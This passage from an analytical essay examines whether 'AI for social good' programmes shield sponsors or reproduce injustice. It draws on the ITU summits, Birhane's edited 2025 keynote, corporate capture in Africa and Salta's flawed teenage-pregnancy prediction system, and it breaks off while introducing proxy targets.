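# AI for Social Good and the Charge That It Covers for Injustice

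## What AI for social good is and what its critics charge

AI for social good usually refers to programmes that apply artificial intelligence to social problems, such as disease, hunger and poor schooling, and that present public benefit, not profit, as their purpose. Universities, charities, governments and UN agencies run them, often with money, software or staff from large technology companies. The field's successes, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Shi, Wang and Fang, 2020), include a system that helps a city decide which water pipes to replace, another that protects wildlife from poachers, and a project that spreads information about HIV prevention among homeless young people.

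Critics dispute that the name fits. Abeba Birhane leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and gave a keynote at the UN's AI for Good summit in 2025. In an interview published in February 2026 by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, she compared AI for good to "building a palace with rotting wood" (Birhane, 2026, *AI for Good*). She argued that the tools learn from data that encode inequality, and that companies such as Microsoft and Google fund good works while they power wars and worsen environmental destruction. She would abandon the term entirely, though she allowed that there might be some surface improvements, such as wider access to the internet and to services. Defenders of the programmes would not call these gains superficial, because a phone may be the only way for a patient with no doctor within reach to get a correct diagnosis.

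### Where the programmes came from

The idea is older than the present boom in AI. In *AI for social good*, Tomašev, Cornebise and colleagues (2020) link it to some 30 years of "information and communication technology for development", an effort to use computers, telephones and the internet against poverty that grew through the 1990s and 2000s. They note that not all of those projects achieved their goals, and conclude that technology magnifies the capacity and intentions of the people who use it but solves nothing by itself. The charity DataKind, founded in 2012, and the University of Chicago's Data Science for Social Good programme, started in 2013, applied the idea to data analysis.

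In 2015 the UN General Assembly adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals, ranging from ending poverty and hunger to climate action, which gave the field a ready-made list of problems. Two years later the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, held its first AI for Good summit in Geneva. Company funding followed on a larger scale in October 2018, when Google's *AI for Social Good* announcement brought the firm's work on flood forecasts, whale protection and famine prediction into one programme. It also opened the AI Impact Challenge, a competition with $25 million for nonprofits, academics and social enterprises. *Accelerating social good with artificial intelligence*, Google's report on the results, counted 2,602 proposals from 119 countries, of which 20 won grants. A third of the proposals came from the United States and 14% from the Middle East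 and Africa, an imbalance the report attributes partly to the call being in English. Google's reviewers also found that some applicants did not need machine learning. Several wanted a deep-learning platform to match people from underserved groups with legal information, which a simple set of written rules could do faster and more cheaply.

Academic interest grew over the same years. Shi and colleagues searched the proceedings of several AI and computing conferences and found 18 papers on social-good topics in 2008 and 246 in 2019. Health made up 32% of the 2019 papers, while agriculture, education and social care trailed throughout the period. Their explanation is that hospitals and traffic systems already produce orderly digital records, whereas social care produces interviews and questionnaires, which are harder to collect and to use in an algorithm. If they are right, researchers have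 chosen problems at least as much for the available data as for the severity of the need.

Those counts are now out of date. For July 2026, ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reported over 12,000 participants from 177 countries, a figure that combines the summit with a sister event on digital development, and Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva as countries debate* (2026) reported a visitor record. A new commission, co-chaired by Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, Marc Benioff, first met there. ITU's *AI for Good* (2026), a briefing for member states, lists more than 785 AI activities across 55 UN bodies and records that 79% of participants at the 2025 summit came from developed countries. These figures show that the label now covers a large undertaking and that the summit's participants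 come mostly from richer countries than those most often promised help, but they don't measure benefit.

### What supporters mean by "social good"

The most detailed definition comes from a group of philosophers and ethicists at Oxford. For Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *How to Design AI for Social Good*, the term covers the design, development and deployment of AI systems in ways that

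1. prevent, mitigate or resolve problems that harm human life or the natural world, and/or
2. enable developments that are socially preferable or environmentally sustainable.

Meeting either condition is enough. Because the definition depends on effects, it excludes a well-intentioned programme that has no results but could include a profitable product. It does not specify who judges whether a development is "socially preferable".

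Floridi and colleagues then used 27 example projects to identify seven factors for designers to weigh. Designers should set requirements that a test could show are unmet, and expand deployment in steps. They should guard against people who game the inputs, consult the people the system will affect and respect their right to ignore its advice, and explain its purpose in terms recipients can understand. They should also obtain consent for personal data, remove variables that are irrelevant to the outcome and could cause unfairness, and leave people free to interpret things for themselves. A team may set a factor aside if it can give a morally defensible reason. Floridi and colleagues argue that considering all seven is necessary but does not guarantee a good result, since new harms may offset the benefit. They also accept that in many situations AI will not be the best answer to a social problem.

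Tomašev and colleagues, who include staff of DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and Oxfam, judge projects by the Sustainable Development Goals. They say a project should have a net positive effect on as many goals as possible and do no avoidable harm to the rest. Most of their ten guidelines concern the working relationship between AI researchers and the organisations that know the problem: realistic expectations, simple methods where these suffice, clear goals, long partnerships and usable data. One of their cases shows why such practical guidelines matter. Shaqodoon, an organisation that collects spoken feedback from Somali citizens on public works, believed it had up to 80,000 recordings for building a model to sort complaints, but only 72 had good labels in an accessible format.

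The goals are a convenient standard because governments have agreed on them, but that agreement settles little about any particular system. *Good Intentions Beyond ACL* (2025), a study of research on language processing, uses a definition drawn from the goals and warns in its ethics discussion that another definition could substantially change its findings. Shi and colleagues think the term's vagueness may be a strength because it lets more researchers in. The computer scientist Ben Green argues instead that a term broad enough to cover both police reform and predictive policing has no meaning, according to Bondi, Xu and colleagues in *Envisioning Communities* (2021).

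Bondi and colleagues, who work in the field themselves, would let the people affected decide what counts as social good. They reject any test that adds up benefits across a population, since a large gain for the majority can hide a loss for a minority. They prefer the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which asks what people are actually able to do and be, and they want each community to say which of these abilities count. This differs from the Oxford definition. If a system checked welfare claims, Floridi and colleagues would expect its designers to consult claimants unless they could justify not doing so, while Bondi and colleagues would let the claimants decide whether the system is for social good. Bondi and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is difficult because communities disagree among themselves.

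### Structural injustice

Much of the criticism depends on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea of structural injustice, which is disadvantage that many people and institutions produce by following ordinary rules. It can arise without any one wrongdoer, and the same processes that expose some groups to deprivation or domination widen the opportunities of others.

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young imagines Sandy, a single mother of two who must leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Sandy works in a suburban shopping mall and spends hours each day on buses. She looks for a home near her job, finds the rents too high, and buys a car so she can live farther out. She finally finds a small flat, but the landlord wants the usual deposit of three months' rent, and she has spent her savings on the car. She and her children now face homelessness, although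 the developer, the employer and the landlord have all obeyed the law and none of them wished her harm.

If the landlord had lied to Sandy or turned her away because of her race, that would be an individual wrong, and she could name the person responsible and perhaps sue. But her trouble comes from a combination of wages, rents, bus routes and deposit rules, and a kinder landlord would solve it only for her family. Young concluded that people who take part in such processes share a responsibility to change them, even if they are not to blame.

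Biased software is a different problem again. If a tenant-screening program wrongly scored single mothers as bad payers, Sandy would face a further obstacle that an engineer could remove. But she would still have nowhere to live if the program predicted without error which applicants could raise the deposit, and the engineer would have nothing to correct.

Floridi and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which prejudice in policing shapes arrest records, developers train predictive software on those records, and the resulting warnings and arrests add more biased data. They recommend removing irrelevant variables and their proxies from the data. This may well make the software fairer, but it doesn't change the priorities that send officers to one neighbourhood more than another.

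### Three separate charges

"AI for social good covers for injustice" can mean at least three things, and critics often move between them without notice.

The cover claim is that the label works mainly to shield companies and sponsors from criticism. Birhane makes this claim when she describes firms pointing to their good deeds as if to say "you can't criticize us". Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet, in *‘AI for Social Good,’ is everywhere, but who is it good for?*, connect the label with "ethics washing", meaning activity that looks ethical but has commercial or political motives. Google's competition is an obvious possible example. Detrick (2018), in *After Its Tough Year in A.I., Google Is Giving $25 Million*, presented the announcement as one of the company's efforts to repair its reputation after employees had quit over a Pentagon contract connected with drones. The timing suggests a motive,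 but it does not show that the competition protected Google from criticism. Detrick's magazine article reported the gift and the scandal together, which is, if anything, a small sign that it did not. Better evidence would come from internal documents, or from comparing how journalists, regulators and the public treat a company before and after they hear of its programmes.

The reproduction claim is that the programmes themselves cause or deepen injustice. Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet give the example of automated welfare, where a system can suspend payments and leave the claimant to fight the bureaucracy, so that people with time and resources recover their rights and others lose them. Supporting the claim requires causal evidence that a programme's users, or others, fare worse than they would have without it. Showing that the programme operates in an unequal society or that its users are poor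 is not enough. The results must also distinguish between groups, because an average can rise while the worst-off lose. A programme can also harm people it never serves, such as the workers who label its data or the communities from which a company takes data in what Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias call data colonialism.

The most far-reaching criticism is the impossibility claim, which holds that nothing built on unjust structures can deliver real social good. The image of the palace and the rotting wood seems to express this claim. Whether it is true depends on what "real" means. If real good means that some people live longer or learn more, without comparable harm to anyone else, then one well-documented programme is enough to refute the claim. If it means removing the structure that made people ill or poor, no clinical trial could refute the claim, but its supporters need to explain why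 a smaller benefit should not count. Birhane says that hunger and violence against women are political problems that AI cannot solve. Even if that is true, a tool might still help some of the people who suffer from them.

Each charge can hold where the others fail. One of Google's 20 grants went to Hand Talk, a Brazilian organisation that translates Portuguese into Brazilian Sign Language through a digital avatar. If a company paid for such a tool only to quiet its critics, and they did fall quiet, the cover claim would be true of that gift, even though deaf users gained and nobody lost. If a welfare office with no corporate sponsor and no publicity automated its decisions and wrongly cut off the claimants least able to appeal, it would reproduce injustice without providing cover for it, and the case would not show what a better programme could do. The impossibility claim is harder to isolate.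 A diagnostic tool that anonymous donors fund and that helps patients at no one's expense protects no reputation and deepens no injustice, and only someone who uses "real good" in the stricter sense would deny that it does any.

Not all critics make all three claims. Hernández Jurado and Maitra (2025), in *The ‘AI for Good’ Agenda*, argue that such programmes can reinforce inequality, but they do not doubt that AI can benefit most of the world. Birhane praises small, community-driven organisations that use technology well and never call their work AI for social good. Those organisations also operate in unequal societies, so her praise is hard to reconcile with the strict impossibility claim. She objects more to who builds the systems and how little proof anyone asks of them. She wants governments to demand sound empirical evidence of benefit before they adopt AI, but she offers her own forecast,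 that these systems are altering the social fabric in favour of the rich, as a suspicion. Evidence on the other side is also thin. Melamed and Ladd, in *People, Power, and AI*, a paper on AI and development prepared with UN support, concede that researchers' knowledge of AI's effects is incomplete and that outcomes differ widely between countries and income groups.

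## Whether the label protects companies and sponsors from criticism

According to the cover claim, someone first calls a programme "good" without saying what would count as good. A company that pays for the programme or appears at its events then gains a favourable association. Journalists, officials and the public look less closely at the company's other business, such as its military contracts, and the company uses the goodwill to influence the rules it works under. Critics have documented the vague use of "good" and the favourable association fairly well, but the drop in scrutiny is harder to show. The claim depends on that drop, because if the company still faces as much criticism as before, it has gained ordinary publicity but no protection.

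### The word "good"

The fullest argument about the term comes from Moore (2019), who wrote *AI for Not Bad* at the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Mumbai, a laboratory that used the phrase "social good" for its own work. The clearest criterion Moore could find in other people's use of the phrase was whether a project concerned a subject such as health, poverty or the climate. Moore calls this the domain definition and objects that it gives nobody a reason to take the name away from a bad project. A hospital system that handles records carelessly or leaves patients worse off is still a health project.

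In 2019 the UN's World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, a data company that also builds crime prediction systems for clients such as the US government. Campaigners for responsible data use protested, even though helping a hunger agency clearly counts as social good when the term is defined by subject area. Moore takes the dispute as evidence that the two sides had different standards, a disagreement that the subject-area definition could not settle.

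Moore's other complaint is that the phrase draws attention to the application and away from what it takes to build and run AI. Training a model uses energy, and poorly paid workers label the data. People may also reuse data for a purpose its collectors never intended. Moore gives the example of information gathered to distribute resources to people on parole and later used in a model that predicted who would reoffend. Moore argues that a project should count as good only if its benefits outweigh such harms. It should also give people more power over their lives, address the conditions that oppress them, and do at least as well as other uses of similar resources. Moore imagines a phone application, designed with a West African community, that screens babies for birth defects. It would pass if putting the same effort into training medical staff would have given the community less access to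 care.

Moore suggests that practitioners who will not commit to a definition should call their field "AI for not bad". The new name has the same weakness, since "not bad" also requires a standard and a weighing of harms and benefits, but it would be much less useful to a sponsor.

Moore considers the objection that the vagueness of "social good" does no harm, since governments regulate "energy" and "manufacturing" without exact definitions. Moore answers that the phrase lets practitioners feel good while they misallocate resources and sustain oppressive systems. The comparison does fail, but for a simpler reason, which is that nobody earns praise just for being in manufacturing. Moore also answers the claim that the phrase is only marketing by pointing out that funders, governments and researchers use it too. However, Moore does not test whether practitioners become complacent, and the essay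 is more about their self-regard than about whether outsiders hold back criticism. It establishes that the phrase could serve as cover, because almost any project can claim it.

### From goodwill to influence

Sponsors do become publicly associated with social good. In a speech published by ITU, the agency's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, described how it was training thousands of students and teachers in AI and robotics with Google and the musician will.i.am. Public thanks from a UN official help a sponsor's reputation, though the training itself may also be useful.

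The most detailed study of what companies do with such goodwill is *AI for social good and the corporate capture of global development*, by Iazzolino and Stremlau (2024). Between 2017 and 2022 they conducted more than 30 interviews with donors, policymakers, aid workers and technology executives, in person in Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa and remotely in the United States and Europe. They conclude that large American technology companies use AI for social good to place themselves between states and citizens, where they will be hard to remove, and to profit from that position.

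Their explanation draws on the anthropologist Tania Murray Li, who studied development projects in Indonesia. Li used the phrase "rendering technical" for the way experts describe a social problem in terms that suit their own tools. The description determines who counts as an expert. It usually leaves out who holds land, money and power, so people stop discussing the problem as political even though it still is.

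In 2014 IBM unveiled Project Lucy, a project to apply its Watson system to African problems. School attendance data were patchy, so researchers at IBM's Nairobi laboratory considered using face recognition to record who came to school. School leaders objected because each school's funding depended on its number of students, and the students compared the scans to surveillance. The researchers had treated missing data as a measurement problem, but for the schools it was also a question of money, and better cameras could not have shown whether the funding rule was fair.

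Iazzolino and Stremlau trace corporate influence through three channels, including policy and infrastructure. Companies influence policy partly through bodies that advise governments. The World Economic Forum, for instance, opened a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco in 2017 and later extended it to 15 countries, including Rwanda and South Africa. Companies have also paid for internet connections in schools, clinics and refugee camps. One executive said the aim was to give people a more stable platform for reaching the company's own services.

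The third channel is datafication, the conversion of human activity into data that a company can analyse. The Danish Refugee Council worked with IBM to forecast displacement in Myanmar and Afghanistan, and a project manager recalled that one of IBM's stated reasons for taking part was to learn how to improve its model. Companies can also use forecasts to sell other services. A former research director at a large corporation in East Africa imagined a technology giant offering a country a flood model that no government would refuse. In that scenario, "flood forecasting becomes like an entry point" for selling cloud services that the government may come to depend on.

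That remark is close to an admission, but the speaker was describing an unnamed "country X" and passing on a worry that civil society groups had raised. Such interviews are good evidence of how insiders think, but they can't show that a particular government weakened a rule or signed a contract because of a charitable project. Finding out would require the contracts or a comparison with governments that had no such project. Iazzolino and Stremlau acknowledge that the arrangements are often secret.

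Some of their own material also points to other causes. A consultant told them that Indian officials wanted to get farming applications to farmers first and discuss ethics afterwards. If so, the officials neglected scrutiny because they wanted results, and companies didn't have to persuade them. Companies have not simply captured governments, either. Nigeria, Rwanda, Ethiopia and Senegal have put control over data on the political agenda, through measures including laws on storing data locally and publicly funded research centres.

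There is better evidence for the narrower point that official language leaves companies out. Juan Grigera of King's College London analysed the wording of the UN Development Programme's 2025 Human Development Report, which was about AI. According to *The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?* (King's Global Affairs, 2026), Grigera found that AI appeared about ten times a page, and about twice a page as the grammatical subject of verbs such as "promises" or "reshapes". The firms that build and finance it received passing mentions at most. The report does cite figures showing that one company makes 92% of the chips that train AI and that three providers hold 67% of cloud computing. Readers could use these figures to criticise those companies, though the report does little to encourage them to.

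### The keynote of July 2025

Birhane's appearance at the AI for Good summit on 8 July 2025 comes closer to showing such protection. She had declined earlier invitations to join panels there, but accepted this one because it was for a keynote. The talk was titled "AI for social good: the new face of technosolutionism". Technosolutionism means treating a political or social problem as one that a technical tool can solve. According to Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, the organisers had the abstract for more than a month and the slides for a week, but told her two hours before the talk that it needed substantial changes. She could either remove the parts they objected to or turn it into an informal conversation without slides.

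Birhane and the organisers went through her slides one by one. She took out every mention of Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". In *AI for good, with caveats* (Goudarzi, 2025), an interview published two days later, she said that she had also removed a slide accusing Meta of obtaining data illegally. She refused to remove one that called for "No AI for War Crimes" above the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers told her that she could not speak unless she deleted the image or added hundreds of other logos, so that it would not single those companies out. They gave way about ten minutes later. Birhane suspects that another speaker's remark about calling *The New York Times* had worried them.

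The talk she then gave was still sharply critical. The published recording lacks the first five or six minutes, and the organisers did not tell her why. In the Digital Watch transcript of the rest, she says that Microsoft and Google advertise their good works while they partner with governments that enable war crimes, and that people who objected lost their jobs. She called on the UN and its members to end their partnerships with the companies, and asked for cloud computing to be regulated as technology with both civilian and military uses. She told the audience that letting her speak was "a good start". Her slides still included a statement that companies that enable war crimes and retaliate against critics are not reliable stewards of social good.

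In reply, ITU told Coda Story that all speakers were welcome to share their personal views on technology's role in society, but it did not deny demanding cuts. Birhane told the same outlet that nobody from the agency had contacted her or apologised.

Some of the cuts don't look like protection for business. ITU has 194 member states and might want to keep "Israel" and "genocide" off its main stage even without corporate sponsors. That doesn't explain the Meta slide, or the proposal to make five logos less conspicuous by showing them among hundreds. Those requests would have spared particular companies, and the organisers made them at an event where, by Birhane's count, 37 of the 82 main-stage speakers came from industry, five from academia and three from civil society. Most of the detail comes from Birhane alone, but ITU has had the chance to contradict it.

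The organisers tried to shield companies from criticism and partly succeeded, since the Meta slide and the word "genocide" were removed. But the audience still heard the speaker name Microsoft and Google. The dispute also led to Goudarzi's interview in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, so the censorship may have brought the speech more attention than it would otherwise have had.

### The summit a year later

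The UN did not end its partnerships. Before the July 2026 summit, ITU (2026) listed Microsoft as a top-tier sponsor, Amazon's cloud business as a second-tier sponsor, and Google and Cisco among the other partners. Of the five companies on the disputed slide, only Palantir was missing. The same announcement listed Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, and Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, among the featured speakers. The summit had introduced an attendance fee, but civil society groups were exempt. The announcement did not set out any rules for reviewing talks. The speaker list shows that critics were invited, but not whether they could have named a sponsor's military contracts without another negotiation in the two hours before the talk.

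The AI for Good Global Commission, which first met at the 2026 summit, raises a more serious question about influence. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) named among its members Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy, Microsoft president Brad Smith, Nvidia founder Jensen Huang and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, alongside heads of state and officials from countries such as Nigeria and Singapore. The commission's *About the Commission* lists among its tasks examining the appropriate level of "intervention" needed for responsible AI. Company leaders will therefore help advise, under the name "AI for Good", on how far governments should restrain companies. Their advice is not binding, since the commission can only convene leaders, study questions and issue calls to action.

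According to its website, the commission includes civil society. More than 45 organisations and individuals disagreed that week in the *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), published by ECNL, a European legal charity. They wrote in a friendly tone and praised ITU's earlier record of bringing different groups together, but they complained of an "apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation" and asked for independent places on the commission itself. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed the letter, told Tech Policy Press in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* that civil society had been present in Geneva but shut out of the commission.

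Events without the label have the same problem. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the intergovernmental meetings from Bletchley in Britain to New Delhi and found that governments had slowly opened them to outside groups, but that those groups' participation remained limited. None of those meetings had "good" in its title. Governments want the companies' money and expertise at these events whatever they are called, and that probably explains more of the imbalance than the name does.

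### Telling cover from publicity

Much of the argument about corporate motives concerns ethics washing, which a critic can prove with a frank internal email. The claim that a gift provides cover needs more evidence, because it is about what other people fail to do. Almost every company that gives money away hopes that people will think better of it. The gift becomes cover when it leads a reporter to drop a story, a regulator to let something pass or a voter to stop objecting.

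Researchers could test for this protection directly by giving two groups of readers the same article about a company's military contract, after telling only one group about the company's flood forecasts, and then asking both how strictly governments should regulate the company. They could also compare how often regulators open cases against a company before and after it starts a programme, using similar companies without programmes as a check. Neither Moore nor Iazzolino and Stremlau attempted such a measurement. Their work concerns language and strategy, and Birhane's evidence concerns the behaviour of one event's organisers.

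Birhane told Goudarzi that companies use social good "as a shield", and in the same answer she called them hypocrites for supplying technology to armies. Critics can make the charge of hypocrisy only because the companies claimed to be doing good. If a firm sold cloud services to an army and never publicized projects on whales or floods, critics could still accuse it of harm, but not of this hypocrisy. The label may therefore increase criticism among some audiences. Without measurements, it is impossible to know whether the label deflects more criticism than it attracts, and the answer could well differ between newspaper readers and a ministry that depends on the company's free software.

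A programme that shielded its sponsor from criticism could still help people, as the sign-language tool example showed. Whatever the sponsor wanted, to find out whether a flood warning works, someone has to check the forecasts and ask who received them and what those people did next.

Motive does give a reason to check which problems a company chooses and whether its support lasts. A company that wants publicity may choose problems that embarrass nobody. A review cited by Iazzolino and Stremlau found that most projects addressed health, while gender equality and the UN goal on peace and justice drew far less attention. This fits the suspicion, but it also fits Shi and colleagues' explanation that researchers go where orderly data already exist. A company may also lose interest. Project Lucy ended early, and Google closed Loon, its scheme to provide internet access from balloons. A clinic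 or school that relies on a sponsor needs to know who will pay once the publicity ends.

### The case for partnerships

Self-interest can also make a programme better. Joshi (2024) argues in *'AI for Good' Partnerships Can Make AI Better* that charities and community organisations know things that AI developers need to learn. One system for estimating cattle weight was trained on large Western breeds. In Kenya it classed healthy, naturally lean local cows as undernourished, and herders lost trust in such tools. An organisation that had worked with those herders for years could have warned the developers, and a correction might have improved the product for other customers too.

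Joshi is nearly as critical of existing partnerships as the opponents are. She thinks too many consist of a company handing over free credits or cheap software and counting uses. She wants developers to help organisations assess risks, agree with them on an acceptable level of risk, and let them keep testing the models, including by deliberately trying to make the models fail. Developers would have to act on the reports, and in return they would learn about markets they hardly know and find faults before paying customers do. Her article is a proposal, and the cattle case shows the failure but does not show that a partnership fixed it. Still, the mechanism is plausible and does not depend on the company's generosity.

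Iazzolino and Stremlau complain that companies treat the data of vulnerable people as "algorithmic fodder". In the case of the refugee forecasts, their evidence includes IBM's wish to improve its model. Joshi would say that a developer that learns from an aid agency's experience is doing what a good partner should. Both descriptions could fit the same exchange. A better forecast of displacement might help an aid agency place food and shelter in time, and it might also help IBM sell forecasts elsewhere. Whether the refugees have a grievance depends on the terms: what the agency may do with the improved model, whether it can stop IBM from using the data for something else, and whether it is free to say publicly that the forecasts were wrong.

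## How social problems become prediction problems

Many critics who make the reproduction claim point to prediction to explain how a programme deepens injustice. Before a team can apply a machine-learning model to homelessness or poverty, it has to turn the problem into a table with one row for each person. The model then learns to fill in one column from the others. The team chooses what to predict, gathers records, gives each person a score and acts on the scores. A structural cause can be left out at any of these steps, even when everyone involved is competent and means well.

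Suppose a city wanted to use AI to reduce homelessness, and Sandy, the mother in Young's example, lived there. Its team might choose to predict whether a household will lose its home within a year. This would be useful to know, but the prediction is about Sandy's household and leaves out the developer who bought her building. The data would come from city offices, which have records of her income, debts and number of children. Landlords don't apply for help, so the offices know much less about them.

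The scoring step also removes causes, but less visibly. A model ranks people by their differences, so a condition that affects everyone in the table equally can't help to rank them. If every landlord in the city asks for a deposit of three months' rent, the deposit column has the same entry in every row and the model can't use it, although that rule kept Sandy out of her flat. Only a comparison with a city that has lower deposits would reveal its effect. At the last step, a caseworker who has no power over deposits receives a list of tenants and offers them whatever the office has, perhaps a small loan or a budgeting course.

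The city could instead have collected eviction records by building and ranked the landlords, or compared districts without scoring anyone. But Hernández Jurado and Maitra argue that enthusiasm for AI favours scoring individuals. They describe how Colombia's planning department changed the system used to decide who qualifies for welfare, so that from 2016 it predicted people's capacity to earn. They argue that this made the criteria harder to see and exclusion harder to challenge. In *Giving by Taking Away*, Magalhães and Couldry (2021) reviewed 18 projects that large technology companies ran or supported, and likewise found that the companies tended to treat social good as a matter of data and probabilities.

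Li's work in Indonesia showed that development experts were recasting social problems as technical ones, or "rendering technical," long before they had machine learning. In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, Zajko (2020) argues that AI adds a tendency to treat unequal data as the problem and the inequality behind the data as out of scope. Zajko calls this approach conservative because it preserves existing arrangements, whatever the developers' politics.

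### Predicting pregnancy in Salta

In Salta, a mostly rural province in northern Argentina, girls under 19 gave birth to 4,914 babies in 2017, more than 18% of the births registered there, according to *What Artificial Intelligence is hiding* (Balmaceda, Pedace and Schleider, 2023). At a Microsoft event in Buenos Aires in March 2018, the company and Salta's Ministry of Early Childhood announced a system to predict teenage pregnancies and school dropouts. Three weeks later the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, said on television that the system could identify, five or six years ahead and by name and address, girls who were "86 per cent predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy.

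The data came from a survey of low-income districts of the provincial capital in 2016 and 2017. It reached just under 300,000 people, of whom 12,692 were girls and young women aged 10 to 19. For minors, the interviewers asked the "head of family" for consent. The fullest account of the system, by Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio (2023), in *Predictive puericulture in Argentina*, lists what the data set held on each girl:

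- her age, ethnicity, country of origin and any disability
- her neighbourhood, the number of people in her household and whether the bathroom had hot water
- whether the head of the household had dropped out of school
- whether she was pregnant or had been before.

The dataset held nothing on contraception, sex education, abortion or sexual violence, and the ministry had not sought data from boys or men. Global Voices' *Decolonising AI* (2020) objects that this blames girls, as if they conceived alone. Balmaceda and colleagues go further, writing that all pregnancies among young girls, and many among older ones, result from rape. The person whose conduct most needed attention was therefore often a man who did not appear in the data.

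Better data would have solved only part of this. Salta did not provide comprehensive sex education until 2018, although a 2007 national law required it. A column for sex education would have contained "no" in almost every row, so the model could not have used it to tell one girl from another. Other causes are even harder to record as data. UNFPA Argentina's *El pediatra me dijo que estaba embarazada* (2026), an interview study by the UN's population agency, found that people in the province still see motherhood as a life project in itself. In rural and indigenous communities, people see pregnancy less as an option than as a destiny, and girls ask what other life there is for them.

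Officials and developers gave three figures for the system, which measured different things. Urtubey's 86% was the supposed chance that a particular girl would become pregnant, though others later repeated it as the model's accuracy. Pablo Abeleira, the ministry's technology coordinator, said the model's precision was "close to 90%" in a pilot test. An article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, quotes the developers as claiming that the system predicted correctly 98.2% of the time.

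*About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019), by the University of Buenos Aires' applied AI laboratory, LIAA, examines a description of the method that a Microsoft employee had posted online and explains why its results could not be trusted. A developer normally sets some records aside, trains the model on the rest and then tests it on the records it has not seen. Pregnant girls were a minority in this data set, so the developer first used SMOTE to create extra, slightly altered copies of their records, and only then divided the data at random. Many girls therefore had one copy in the training set and a near-identical copy in the test set, and the model could score well by memorising them. LIAA compares this to a model that is given only the girls' names. It could learn nothing about who will become pregnant, but it would recognise the same names in the test.

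LIAA also doubted the records, because families often hide a pregnancy or end it in secret, and some social groups can do so more easily than others. Its third objection would apply even if the records were perfect. The survey asked whether a girl was or had been pregnant, and recorded her home as it was on the day of the interview. To predict pregnancies five or six years ahead, the developers would have needed data on girls' lives from five or six years before they became pregnant. At best, the model could estimate which girls were or had been pregnant, which the survey had already asked them.

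The last step is the least documented. At the March event Urtubey had spoken of almost 500 girls whom "we have to go look for today". Balmaceda and colleagues found nothing stating what officials would do when they reached a girl, how they would follow up or how they would measure the effect. The same ministry had planned a response and follow-up for its child-health alerts. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Cómo los gobiernos pueden usar la tecnología para combatir la pobreza*, a favourable account of that system, describes how a teacher or priest can raise an alarm on learning that a child has had vomiting and diarrhoea for two days. Protocols then determine who does what and when, and the ministry follows the case until it is resolved. That system also gathers sensitive information about poor families, but its alerts lead to treatment.

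### The abortion debate

Argentina's Congress began hearings on legalising abortion the same week that Urtubey appeared on television, and the programme showed him on a split screen beside live pictures of protesters. Urtubey opposed legalisation, as did Abel Albino, the founder of CONIN, a child-nutrition charity that helped implement the system. Albino also campaigned against contraceptives and against sex education in schools. The other partners included UNICEF and a housing charity, so the project was not tied to a single political side.

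Paz Peña and Joana Varon, whom Hagerty and colleagues quote, argue that the system gave opponents of abortion a convenient excuse: the state has no need to change the law if it can foresee and prevent teenage pregnancies. Hagerty and colleagues trace the system to puericulture, an early twentieth-century movement in Argentina that set out to improve the population by supervising mothers. They point to the home visits, the detailed files on women and the lack of interest in men. They accept that they don't know how far Albino shaped the system, and the resemblance doesn't prove that anyone meant to revive the older movement. But a shortage of data is unlikely to explain why the table covered neither abortion nor contraception, since the officials involved opposed abortion and were working with a charity whose founder rejected contraception.

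The provincial government that took office after the 2019 elections ended the programme. By then officials had shared it with other Argentine provinces and with Colombia. The World Wide Web Foundation asked the ministry to document the system's effects, but the ministry never acted on the request, so nobody can say whether the system prevented any pregnancies or harmed any girl by listing her. The intrusion on privacy is much better documented. The government had access to all the data that the partner organisations collected, and a journalist visiting the ministry watched an official open a random file, which showed a pregnant 16-year-old's medical history and the make-up of her household.

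### What "90% accurate" can mean

The ministry would have learned little even from a valid figure of 90%. Suppose 500 of 10,000 girls, or 5%, will become pregnant, and a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Sensitivity is the share of girls who will become pregnant that the model flags, and specificity is the share of those who will not that it clears.

| | Will become pregnant | Will not | Total |
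|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 950 | 1,400 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 8,550 | 8,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The model identifies 450 of the 500 girls who will become pregnant, but it also flags 950 who will not, so about two-thirds of the girls it flags are errors. Girls who will not become pregnant outnumber the rest by 19 to one, and even a small error rate in such a large group produces many errors. The model is right about 9,000 of the 10,000 girls, or 90%. A model that flagged nobody would be useless, yet it would be right about 9,500 girls, or 95%.

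The harm done by the 950 wrong flags depends on what happens to the girls who are flagged. If a nurse offers each of them a private appointment, a girl who doesn't need it loses an hour. If officials visit the family and say a computer has predicted that their 13-year-old will become pregnant, she may suffer for years. The ministry could instead offer the same help to all 10,000 girls, which would reach all 500 without singling anyone out. Using a list despite its errors makes sense only when the help is too scarce or too expensive to give to everyone. It wasn't obvious that this was the case for sex education in Salta, since every pupil was already entitled to it by law.

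### Cost in place of illness

Many programmes have no record of what people care about, so developers predict something measurable instead, called a proxy target. The standard example comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial system used there, drawing on its inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health.

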